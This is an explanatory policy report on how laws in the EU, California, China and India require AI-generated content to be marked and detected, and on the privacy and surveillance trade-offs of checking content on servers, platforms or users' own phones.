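# Privacy and surveillance costs of laws that require AI-content detection

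## How AI-generated content is checked and who can see it

AI-content detection means determining whether an AI system made or altered a picture, recording, video or text. Laws in the European Union, California, China and India now require companies to mark what their AI systems generate, and some also require them to offer the public a tool that finds the marks. The EU requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. By the end of July, the European Commission had counted about 190 signatories to its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out how companies can comply.

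A provider builds or offers the AI system that generates the content, as Google and OpenAI do. A platform, such as a social network, file-sharing service or messaging app, distributes what other people post or send. Any check for AI origin runs on somebody's computer, and if that computer belongs to a provider or a platform, the company may end up with a copy of whatever people wanted to check.

Suppose twelve neighbours share an encrypted group chat, and one of them posts a picture of the local school on fire. Another neighbour wants to know whether AI made it. The picture may be a real photograph, the output of an image generator, or a real photograph touched up with an AI tool. The neighbour has only a phone and the file as it arrived, and doesn't know which program, if any, produced it.

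### Four kinds of signal

The most exact signal is signed metadata, a record of origin attached to the file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it, and its records are called Content Credentials. The provider's software records what made the picture, computes a hash of the picture (a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes) and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), describes the check in three steps: find the record, confirm that the signature comes from a signer on a trusted list, and compute the hash again to see whether the file still matches. Checking requires no secret key, so an ordinary phone can do it. A screenshot loses the record, however, because the record is attached to the file and isn't part of the picture itself.

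Software watermarks content by changing its pixels, sound or choice of words by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find later, often even after compression or cropping. The best-known example is SynthID, which Google DeepMind created and which OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted. A detector for one watermark normally cannot find another, so someone who does not know which program made a picture does not know which detector to try. The Code offers providers several remedies, including a signpost, which is a publicly readable sign in the content that any software can use to identify the right provider's detector.

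Watermark detectors tend to run on the provider's own server, so pictures have to be sent there to be checked. A large part of the reason is that someone who can run a detector without limit can alter a marked picture bit by bit until the detector stops responding, which security researchers call an oracle attack. Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening their detectors to the public.

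A fingerprint, also called a perceptual hash, requires no change to the picture. It is also a short code computed from the file, but it is designed so that resizing or re-encoding the picture leaves the code nearly the same. A provider can store the fingerprint of everything its system generates, and a suspect picture can later be checked by computing its fingerprint and looking for a near match on the list. Online services have long used this method to find known images of child abuse. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) notes that one advantage in that use is that the service can recognise such an image without having a copy.

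For AI content, the list of fingerprints grows with every picture anyone generates, and it amounts to a record of what users have made. The Code therefore treats fingerprints as an optional extra that cannot satisfy the law alone, and it requires limited retention. Storing only the fingerprints does not remove the privacy problem. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of openly available tools, found that fingerprints computed without a secret key leak content when someone publishes them. Fingerprints are still useful alongside watermarks. In the same benchmark, the strongest image watermark and the strongest image fingerprint that a service could legally ship failed on different copies, so each catches some pictures that the other misses.

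A forensic classifier is a machine-learning model trained on real and generated examples, and it estimates from the picture alone which group the picture resembles. Unlike signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, it doesn't depend on the provider having cooperated when the picture was made, so it is the only one of the four methods that can be used on content from a generator that never marked its output or kept a list of it. It is also the least dependable. Young and colleagues speculate that a company's own classifiers could reach about 95% accuracy when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. For off-the-shelf tools on hard test sets, they cite a precision below 70%, which means that more than three in ten of the pictures flagged as AI were not. The drafters of the Code judged forensic detection too immature to meet the legal standard and left it optional.

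### What a wrong answer costs

Every detector that tolerates edits will sometimes flag a picture that carries no mark or appears on no list. Its false positive rate is the share of such pictures that it flags. In October 2025, DeepMind researchers tested a version of the SynthID image watermark meant for outside partners. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector found 99.72% of marked images, even under the worst alterations tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

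A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about one in every thousand unmarked pictures. The share of its flags that are wrong depends on how many of the pictures are marked. If 10 of 10,000 pictures are marked, the detector will find all ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so half its flags are mistakes. If half the pictures are marked, only about one flag in a thousand is a mistake. The risk of a wrong flag is small for someone checking a single picture, but a service that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about a million. If each flag sent the picture to a human reviewer, strangers would see a million private pictures.

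A correct flag can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool to give it a genuine AI mark. A crude detector then reports the photograph as AI-made or AI-altered, and people dismiss it. For example, a neighbour's real photograph of a burning school might be flagged only because somebody used AI to remove a lamp post from the foreground.

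A "not detected" result proves even less. According to Google's explanation, as summarised by Rijo, an AI picture may go undetected because its maker does not use SynthID or because heavy editing has degraded the signal. People also remove marks on purpose. The EBU, the association of European public-service broadcasters, warns journalists that internet users have built tools that claim to strip SynthID from a file.

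### Where the check runs

Under the Code, a provider may offer its detector as a published specification that anyone can implement, as software, or as a cloud service. This choice determines whose computer processes the picture being checked.

The most visible arrangement at present is a cloud service, where the user uploads the picture to the provider's server. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 6 October 2026, and it recognises the marks of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Google deletes the upload after returning the result, but Rijo notes that it keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. No one can use the site anonymously, because users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, as a Google representative confirmed to Simons (2026) for *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. OpenAI runs a similar public page for images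 and audio. The Code requires signatories to delete uploads immediately, apart from minimal data such as traffic logs kept for security.

A platform's server can check content without a separate upload because the content is already there. Abelson and colleagues describe this process for illegal images. The platform picks a fingerprinting method, an outside body supplies a list of fingerprints, and the server compares everything users send against the list. Suspected matches can go to human reviewers, and confirmed ones may go to the police. The check gives the platform no new access to content, but it puts every user's content to a new use.

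The third place where content can be checked is the user's own device. Since September 2026, the Android version of Google Messages has shown a received picture's Content Credentials when the user presses on the picture and opens its details, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026). Security specialists distrust software on a device that its owner controls, because the owner can tamper with it. Young and colleagues think this matters a lot for signing, where a tampered program could forge records, but much less for checking, where owners who tamper would only be "attacking themselves". Malware could still change the result that the user sees.

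A device and a server can also share the work of checking a picture without the server receiving it. The Code encourages a mild version of this, in which the provider requests, where technically feasible, only a derivative of the content that does not reveal its meaning. Cryptography offers stronger tools, such as private lookup, which lets a user learn whether an item is on a server's list without revealing the item to the server. Another, private set intersection, finds the items that two parties' lists have in common and conceals the others. Both suit fingerprints, since a fingerprint is an entry on a list. Watermark detection is harder to do on encrypted data because the detector has to process the picture itself.

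### Encrypted chats and client-side scanning

A platform's server cannot check messages that are end-to-end encrypted. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only keys on the members' phones can unscramble it. The messaging company's servers carry only the scrambled version of the picture of the school, so the company cannot look for a watermark, compute a fingerprint or read the Content Credentials. Abelson and colleagues observe that companies moderating such services work mostly from user complaints and data about the traffic.

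Encryption keeps the messaging service from seeing the picture, but any of the twelve neighbours can still save it and upload it to Google without the other eleven finding out. Assistants built into chat apps create a similar gap. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* explains that when someone in a WhatsApp conversation asks Meta AI a question, that part of the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted and Meta may use it for AI training, while the rest of the chat stays protected.

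Client-side scanning gets around encryption by moving the platform's check onto the phone, which has access to each picture before encrypting it or after decrypting it. The process is nearly the same as on a server, except that the list arrives in a software update and the phone does the comparing. Possible matches then typically go to a server for a second check and perhaps to the authorities, though some designs only warn the user or a child's parent. Apple proposed such a system for photographs in 2021, starting a dispute that continues.

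Abelson and colleagues, fourteen computer-security researchers, oppose client-side scanning because it searches everyone's devices, without individual suspicion, for content that others have chosen. They do not object to file inspection itself, which antivirus programs also do on the owner's behalf. They add that only policy decisions limit a scanning system to its original targets.

Checking for AI marks could fall on either side of that line. When the neighbour taps a picture to read its Content Credentials, the check serves the neighbour. If a government required messaging apps to test every picture and report the marked ones, that would be client-side scanning, and it could use the same signal and much of the same code.

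### Four questions for any design

What separates the two cases is control over the check, together with the path that the content and the result take afterwards. Four questions bring this out:

1. Who sees the content?
2. Who learns the result?
3. Who chooses what the check searches for?
4. Can the user refuse?

When someone uploads a picture to SynthID Detector, Google receives the picture, learns the result, and can link both to the user's account because the tool requires a login. Google and its partners decide which marks the detector recognizes. The user can choose not to upload the picture, but the person who sent it and anyone who appears in it cannot prevent the upload.

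A private lookup against a provider's list of fingerprints keeps the provider from learning either the picture or the result. It does not by itself ensure that the list covers only AI-generated content. Whoever keeps the list can add entries that have nothing to do with AI, and a person who sees only "match" or "no match" can't tell. This is a smaller problem if the result stays on that person's phone, and a serious one if the app also reports matches to someone else.

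Reading signed metadata on the phone does well on all four. The picture need not leave the device, only the neighbour learns the result, the search covers a published format, and the neighbour can choose not to check. Somebody still has to keep the list of trusted signers, which gives them a say in whose records count. If the picture reached the group as a screenshot, the phone will find no record, whether or not AI made the picture.

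## What EU and California law requires of AI providers

EU and California law now require AI providers to mark the pictures their image generators make and to offer a way to find the mark. Without the mark and a way to find it, the neighbour who wonders about the picture of the burning school could not check it. Neither law requires providers to search people's chats for AI pictures. Both describe the tool people can use to check a file, and if they required people to upload the file, companies would receive the pictures no matter how good the alternatives to uploading became.

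### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers pictures, sound, video and text, and binds companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) split it into a duty to mark and a duty to make detection possible, so a provider that marks all its output but gives nobody a way to detect the marks breaks the law.

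Article 50(2) also requires marks and detectors to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. "Robust" means that they withstand both ordinary alterations, such as compression, and deliberate attacks. "Interoperable" means that people can detect AI content regardless of which provider marked it.

The article does not mention uploading. Under the Commission's guidelines, detection should rely on public industry standards that any third party can implement, and the detector should ideally run on the user's own device. Where no such standard exists, as with watermarks at present, a provider may use its own detector, even a server-side one, for a limited time, until a standard one emerges that is "secure, privacy-preserving and locally executable". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court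 of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Article 50(5) is more awkward for privacy. It requires providers to give people the information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. Read literally, this would mean that the neighbour must learn where the picture came from on first seeing it in the chat, and the only way to guarantee that would be to check every picture as it arrived. The Commission avoids this by treating "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the detector to verify a piece of content. This reading of "exposure" is generous, but it keeps detection voluntary.

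Article 50(2) concerns how content was made, so the Commission also concludes in its guidelines that providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection. It adds that they should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is complete.

Small edits made with AI tools, such as removing dust spots, blurring faces or adjusting colours, are exempt from the duty. Removing an object is exempt only if it doesn't change what the picture means, so taking a lamp post out of a real photograph of the school would probably be exempt. But a provider may mark the edited photograph anyway, so a genuine photograph could still get a misleading "AI" flag.

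### Deadlines, fines and signatories

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the AI Act to give providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Providers do not have to mark content made before 2 August, and the duty presumably does not cover pictures that older systems made during the four-month grace period either. The picture of the school could therefore be AI-made and unmarked without anyone having broken the rules.

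The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

The European Commission's guidelines took longer to come into use. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted, with 23 language versions.

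Many of the best-known providers have chosen to comply through the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in June. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the code adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part for providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, xAI and Apple are not on the list, although Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, named Apple as a partner on Google's SynthID watermark.

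Companies can lawfully decline to sign the Code, but the European Commission expects non-signatories to show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and to answer more requests for information.

### Two layers of marking

According to the European Commission's Code, in most cases no single technique meets all four legal standards. Signatories must therefore mark pictures, sound and video with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The watermark is meant to cover screenshots and other copies that have lost their metadata.

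There are two main exceptions. An AI system built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation, needs only one layer if its output can't leave the product. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content. The Code encourages providers to add the names of the company and the system and the time of generation, but to leave out anything privacy-sensitive. If a user asks to add personal details, the Code encourages the provider to put them in a separate field from the AI record, so that a detector can read the record without reading those details.

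### What the Code requires of a detector

A signatory may combine the three permitted forms of detector: specification, software and cloud service. The Code encourages signatories who choose software to make it run on most operating systems, including phones where feasible, with modest hardware. The Code doesn't rank the three forms, so a provider that offers only a cloud service complies for now. Whatever its form, the detector has to cover every marking technique the provider uses, so a phone app that reads only the metadata would not be enough.

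Providers must give the general public free access to the detector if the public may come across the content. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if running the detector is expensive. A provider may reserve text-watermark detectors for verified experts, because these detectors are less reliable and could mislead people. Somebody who wants to check a suspicious message may therefore have no detector available.

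Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free access to the detector, with no limit on volume. Police can therefore check the whole photo library of a seized phone, or a large collection of images from the web. The Code sets no conditions on how police obtained the files. Their access doesn't entitle them to see what anyone else has submitted. If the detector is a cloud service, the files police submit pass through the provider's server, so the company also handles police evidence.

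Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which must contain at least a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and a time stamp. The signed copy is useful to a journalist or a court, because anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the result belongs to it.

A purely local tool can't easily provide this receipt. The phone can compute the hash, but a signature from the detector proves little if the phone's owner can extract the signing key and sign any result. The provider could keep the key on its server and sign a hash that the phone sends, but it would then be certifying a check it didn't observe. The Code doesn't specify whose signature counts. Since the receipt is only needed on request, a provider could run ordinary checks on the phone and ask for the file only when someone wants a receipt.

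### Privacy rules for uploads

Sub-measure 2.1.3 of the Code applies to any detector that requires people to upload content. The provider must delete the content immediately, which the drafters call "zero retention". It must also treat the content as privacy-sensitive, protect it in transit and in storage, and use it only for detecting marks.

The single purpose has exceptions that let the provider process data for security and abuse prevention, to make sure that the detector works effectively, and for feedback or improvements that users have chosen to support. The second exception is loose enough that a company could argue it needs to study the pictures its detector got wrong. The deletion rule limits that argument because the company may not keep a verbatim copy, but a hash or fingerprint isn't one. The signature that Google keeps for 24 hours would have to qualify as minimal data kept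 for security.

If a provider followed the Code's advice to request only a derivative of the content, the neighbour's phone could compute a set of numbers from the picture and send only those. But the Code only "encourages" this, by which it means that signatories can choose whether to do it.

One modest protection is that detection must still work after small local changes. The drafters give the example of a user who blurs faces before submitting a picture. The neighbour could blur the people standing outside the school and still expect an answer.

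The final Code only requires a cloud-based detection tool to be accessible to users in the Union, and transfers of personal data to other countries to follow EU data protection law. An American provider can therefore process a European's upload in the United States if it has a legal basis for the transfer. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary of the Code by the law firm Freshfields, goes further than the text and states that providers must host their detection tools within the EU or make them possible to run locally.

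### Finding the right detector by February 2027

For signed metadata, the Code's drafters consider the problem of finding the right detector solved, because a common standard exists. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four remedies:

1. a standard access method that lets one tool pass a query to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers;
2. a signpost in the content;
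3. a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join;
4. another solution that works comparably well.

The choice affects how many companies receive the picture. A tool that forwards queries without knowing whose watermark to look for may have to send the picture to several providers. The Code forbids such unnecessary traffic where a signpost or something similar is available to read. With a signpost, the phone can identify the right provider by itself, so at most one company receives the picture. A shared detector on a server would collect everyone's queries in one place, and its operators could see what people across Europe find suspicious. If the same group distributed its detector as software, the queries could stay on people's phones.

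According to Freshfields, the second draft of the Code, from March 2026, required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video, but the final version made it one of four options. If the final version had kept this requirement, any phone could have read at least one durable mark without contacting a provider. However, an attacker can also read such a mark, and so can tell when an attempt to remove it has worked.

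### California's disclosure verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applied in its original form from 2 August 2026 until 30 September, when SB 1000 rewrote it with immediate effect. The news organisation CalMatters (2026) publishes the text.

The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a student who puts an image generator on a public website now has the same basic duties as Google. It also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label for their content, and renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name fits better because the tool is mainly meant to find the provider's own marks, not to guess whether an unmarked picture is AI-made. The duties cover images, video and audio but not text.

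Most of the tool's required features would suit a program on the user's phone.

| What the Act requires | Could a local program do it? |
|---|---|
| The tool is free and open to the public | Yes, as a free download |
| Users can assess whether the provider's system created or altered the content | Yes, if the program can read the provider's marks |
| The tool shows any data about the system of origin that it finds | Yes |
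| The tool hides personal information unless the person concerned expressly consented to its inclusion | Yes, although other software may still be able to read the same metadata |
| Users can upload content or give a URL | Depends on what "upload" means |
| Users can run the tool without visiting the provider's website, for example through an API | Yes, and more naturally than a website could |
| The provider collects feedback on how well the tool works | Yes, through an optional form |

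A provider may not collect, use, retain, sell or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the content it processes, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. It also may not require more personal information than that for access to the tool. It is debatable whether the login Google requires for SynthID Detector meets this test. The Act allows reasonable limits on access to address demonstrable security risks, and Google could argue that it requires accounts to prevent abuse.

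Providers may send users to a third party's tool instead of running their own, as long as it meets the same requirements, works with the provider's marks and is clearly accessible from the provider's interface. Small providers will probably do this. One independent organisation could publish a single app for hundreds of generators, so none of those companies would receive the pictures users check.

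The mark California requires creates a privacy risk that the EU rules avoid. Where technically feasible, it must include the name of the provider, the system and its version, the time, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. California's Act leaves open what the identifier identifies. If it is different for every picture and the provider keeps records, the provider could trace a picture back to the account that made it. The provider may also put the information on a permanent web page and include only a link in the mark. When a phone opens the link, the operator of the page learns that somebody is checking that picture, even though the picture never leaves the phone.

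### Does "upload" rule out a local tool?

The Act requires that the tool "allows a user to upload content" or provide a URL. In ordinary use, uploading means sending a file to another computer. A city attorney, who can sue under the Act, could argue that a program that never sends files doesn't let users upload them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

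There are good reasons to read "upload" more loosely. The Act defines terms such as "metadata" and "minor modification" but not "upload", and it never requires the tool to run on the provider's computer. Opening a picture in an app gives the content to the tool, just as submitting it through a web form does. The privacy clause covers any content "processed by" the tool, which fits a local program as well as a server. The legislature also found that rules in this area need to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

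The URL is easier because a phone can download the picture from the link and check it there. The website that hosts the picture receives a request, but the provider learns nothing.

The privacy clause also makes the meaning of "upload" matter more. If the Act requires a tool that runs on a server, collecting people's pictures is strictly necessary to comply. If a local tool satisfies the Act, a provider will find it hard to argue that collecting them is necessary, at least for marks that a phone can read.

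The looser reading seems better, but a cautious provider need not rely on it. It can offer a local program together with an optional upload page, either its own or a third party's. Even on the strict reading, users must be able to upload but don't have to. The provider may need to have a server available, but if it also offers a local check, the neighbour's picture can stay on the phone.

### Why watermark detectors still end up on servers

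Under both laws, a provider can let people check signed metadata on their own devices, but metadata alone isn't enough. Signatories of the Code also need a watermark. California requires a mark that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and metadata that disappears in a screenshot hardly meets that standard.

However, oracle attacks make it risky to publish a watermark detector. The Code requires signatories to protect access to a detector when uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and it encourages them to limit the number of queries. Access controls and query limits are much easier to enforce on a server than on a user's phone. California's exception for security risks also favors running detectors on servers.

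EU regulators can't simply demand a detector that runs on the user's device and resists such attacks, or one that works on encrypted pictures. According to the European Commission, a provider doesn't have to use technology that isn't yet developed or on the market, and the state of the art doesn't necessarily include experimental research. Providers must keep up as the technology matures, and the Code commits signatories to adopt interoperability standards as they emerge. Until the technology matures, the requirement that marks be robust will probably lead to more pictures being sent to providers' servers than the word "upload" does.

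## What the law requires of platforms

When a law requires a platform to look for marks of AI generation, the platform has to check everything its users post, whereas a provider's detector receives only the files that someone chooses to check. California, China and India have passed such laws, which differ in how closely platforms have to look. The EU bars its member governments from making platforms monitor everything.

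### California: reading standard marks

California's platform duties come from AB 853, a 2025 law that the Legislature revised in September 2026 with AB 2713. From 1 January 2027, the revised text (CalMatters, 2026) requires large platforms to detect whether the content they distribute carries provenance data, meaning information about its origin and editing history. Platforms must show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device such as a camera, and must let users inspect the data. They also may not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature, as far as that is technically feasible.

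The duties cover only data that follows or is compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. In practice, this is mainly Content Credentials, the signed metadata of the C2PA standard. A platform doesn't have to look for a watermark that only its maker's detector can read, or guess whether an unmarked picture is AI-made. Instagram can therefore show an unmarked AI picture of the burning school without a label and still comply.

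This kind of check adds little surveillance on a public social network, because the picture is already on the platform's server and software can read the embedded record without analysing what the picture shows. The check will also cover ordinary photographs, since California will require new cameras and phones to embed a record by default from 2028.

The platform's use of the records is a bigger concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of AB 2713, notes that metadata can contain personal information about whoever made or edited a file. AB 2713 therefore relieves platforms of any duty to keep or display personal information, but it doesn't forbid them to keep it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the May 2025 version of AB 853 would have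 barred platforms from retaining personal provenance data from content that users shared. The Legislature dropped that ban before passing the law. Providers may use personal information from their detectors only as far as strictly necessary, but the Act sets no similar limit on platforms, so a platform could keep a list of which accounts post AI pictures.

The duty in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* originally covered data "embedded into or attached to" content. AB 2713 also extended it to data "otherwise associated with" the content. Some provenance systems store the record online and use a watermark or fingerprint in the picture to find it. If the new phrase covers such records, a platform might have to compute a fingerprint of every upload and send it to an outside database. The committee probably didn't intend this, since its analysis describes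 all the changes as non-substantive except those about downloads and stripping.

In its *Floor Alert* (2025), a letter urging legislators to reject AB 853, the industry group TechNet objected that the bill left unclear whether platforms are responsible for third-party or embedded content, such as a video that plays inside a post but is hosted on another company's server. The revised text still covers content "distributed on" the platform and doesn't settle the question.

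A platform that ignored the duties for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day at $5,000 each. That is a small amount for a company the size of Meta, and gives it little reason to inspect more than the law requires.

### Which messaging services are covered

SB 1000's definition of a large online platform, as published by CalMatters, covers public-facing social media, file-sharing services, "mass messaging" platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. A mass messaging platform is a direct messaging service that lets users send content to more than 100 people at once.

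Coverage depends on the largest group a messaging service allows. WhatsApp permits groups of about a thousand people, so even a WhatsApp chat among twelve neighbours appears to be covered. A service could fall outside the definition by capping its groups at 100. No group-size threshold applies to file-sharing services, so an encrypted one would be covered once it had enough users.

The May 2025 version of AB 853 covered any "messaging platform", along with advertising networks and web browsers. The final version is narrower, but it has no exemption for end-to-end encryption.

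California legislators have addressed encryption in other bills. The California Legislature's *AB 1137*, on reporting abusive material on social media, excludes end-to-end encrypted messaging from its definition of a social media platform. In a letter to legislators published by TechFreedom (2023), scholars praised changes to another bill that removed liability for merely offering encryption or refusing to scan all messages. A court could conclude that the Legislature deliberately left encrypted services covered by AB 853, or that it never considered them. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last analysis before the final vote, gives Instagram and X as examples. Neither it nor TechNet's letter mentions encryption.

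Encrypted services can also base an argument on the word "public-facing." If it means that the content is public, private chats fall outside the definition. If it means that anyone can sign up, as opposed to a company's internal chat system, WhatsApp is covered. The second reading is more natural for messaging, because few direct messages are public.

### Can an encrypted app comply?

Suppose the neighbours' chat runs on a covered service. The company's servers can't read the metadata of an encrypted picture, but the app on each phone can decrypt the picture, look for Content Credentials, check the signature and show a label beside the picture. Google Messages on Android already reads Content Credentials.

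This design appears to meet the duty. The law requires a platform to "detect" provenance data but doesn't specify on whose computer, and the company detects the data through the app it writes. All the output the law requires goes to users, and no provision requires the company to learn, log or report the result.

A city attorney could argue that a check on the user's phone is the user's and not the platform's. But under that reading, a large service would have to weaken its encryption or shrink its groups, and the Legislature is unlikely to have meant to require this without discussing it.

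Some of the choices that the law leaves to the platform could still leak information:

- A platform may let users inspect the data by linking to another company's website, which would then learn of each visit. An encrypted app can avoid this by displaying the data itself, which the law also allows.
- If the record is stored online, the phone has to fetch it, and whoever runs the database may be able to tell which picture the phone has received.
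- The sender's app could copy the record out of the picture and send it unencrypted to the company's server. The server could then do the labelling, but the company would know who was sending AI pictures. The Act doesn't rule this out.

The ban on stripping data creates a problem for messaging apps, which often shrink pictures and discard their metadata before sending them. This saves bandwidth and can keep a photograph from revealing where the sender lives. To keep that privacy protection and comply with the ban, a covered app would have to remove the location but keep the record of AI origin. Shrinking the picture also changes its hash, so the old record no longer matches. The app would have to send the original file or add a new signed record of the change, unless the company could show that neither was technically feasible.

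Because the duty applies to all distributed content, the app would probably check every picture automatically, rather than when a user asks, and the neighbours could refuse only by leaving the service. The check does them little harm as long as the result stays on the phone. A later law that required the app to report what it found would turn the same check into client-side scanning.

### China: three labels and a campaign

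The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have applied since 1 September 2025. AI providers must write a label into each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users must declare AI content when they publish it. Platforms then have to sort posts into three groups:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it is.
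2. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it may be.
3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it adds a notice that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the file. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, the platform's metadata also records whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI. So if a classifier wrongly flags a real photograph of the school as suspected AI, anyone who downloads the photograph may get a copy with that classification in its metadata.

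On a strict reading, the third group doesn't require a platform to look for traces. The Measures prescribe what it must do when it detects them. Yu Yonghe, head of a technical bureau at China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), takes this view in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu says that because platforms' recognition abilities are limited, the rules don't make detection mandatory and instead rely on a cheaper combination of users' declarations and traces that platforms identify.

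Whatever the labelling rules require, pressure from the authorities makes platforms unlikely to stop at reading metadata. Yu reports that Douyin, Weibo and other big platforms added notices to more than 220 million items in the first four months, but does not say how many were confirmed and how many were guesses. The CAC has also run a campaign against misuse of AI, covering false information, impersonation and vulgar content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Major platforms responded by strengthening their detection systems and expanding their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. Authorities in Beijing directed platforms to improve their systems for finding new variants of banned material.

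The Measures set only one record-keeping period, which applies to services that generate AI content. If such a service gives a user content without a visible label at the user's request, it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This creates a record of the people who asked for unlabelled files. Platforms have no equivalent duty to log their checks.

Tracing is still one of the system's aims. Yu lists "who generated it" among the questions that labelling should answer, and the Ministry of Public Security was one of the four bodies that issued the Measures. The reference numbers could let a provider or platform look up the account behind a file if it keeps the records. The metadata names only the last platform to distribute the file. This choice was made to save costs, but it also limits how far anyone can follow the file's path from the metadata alone.

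The rules for platforms and users concern "published" content, and the Measures contain no provision on private chats.

### India: checking what users declare

India's amendments to its Information Technology Rules of 2021 took effect on 20 February 2026. They apply to sound, pictures and video that somebody has made or altered with a computer so that they seem real. Routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses are exempt, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026).

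Rule 4(1A), the central provision for platforms, covers social media services with more than five million registered users in India. Before a user's content appears, the platform must ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic. The platform must then verify the declaration using technical measures, such as automated tools, and label the content if either the declaration or the check shows that it is synthetic. An explanation attached to the rule calls for reasonable and proportionate measures, but it also makes the platform responsible for ensuring that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label.

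Platforms that break the rules can lose their safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. This is a much greater threat than California's penalty of $5,000 a day. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that the amendments also cut the deadline for removing unlawful material after official notice from 36 hours to three, and shortened the deadline for dealing with some complaints about nudity or impersonation to two hours. Singh expects such deadlines to make platforms rely more on automated systems, which may remove parody and political commentary along with deepfakes.

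Rule 4(1A) applies when users display, upload or publish something. These words fit a public post, but "upload" could also cover sending a picture in a chat. An encrypted service would then have to ask the neighbour whether the picture of the school was AI-generated, and check the answer on the neighbour's phone before sending the picture. That would be far more intrusive than reading Content Credentials when the picture arrives.

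### The EU ban on general monitoring

The AI Act's marking and detection duties fall on providers of AI systems. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, bars authorities from placing platforms and other online services under a general obligation to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

The Court of Justice of the EU distinguished general from specific monitoring under an older version of this ban. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), it held that a court could not order a social network to filter everything its users stored in order to find pirated music. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), it allowed a court to order the removal of posts identical to one already found illegal, even though Facebook would have to search for them.

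An EU country that copied India's rule would probably break Article 8, because platforms would have to examine every upload. California's rule is a closer case, because platforms must open every file but only to read a standard record that has nothing to do with illegality. A platform would still have a good chance of defeating such a rule, because Article 8's ban on monitoring isn't limited to searches for illegal content. A government could argue in response that reading the record is a technical formality.

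Article 8 restrains governments, not companies, so a platform may still choose to check every upload for AI marks. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users can take to reduce the risks their services create. Those platforms face some pressure to check for deepfakes, but no law requires them to examine every post. Proposals to scan messages for images of child abuse have put more pressure on Article 8's ban.

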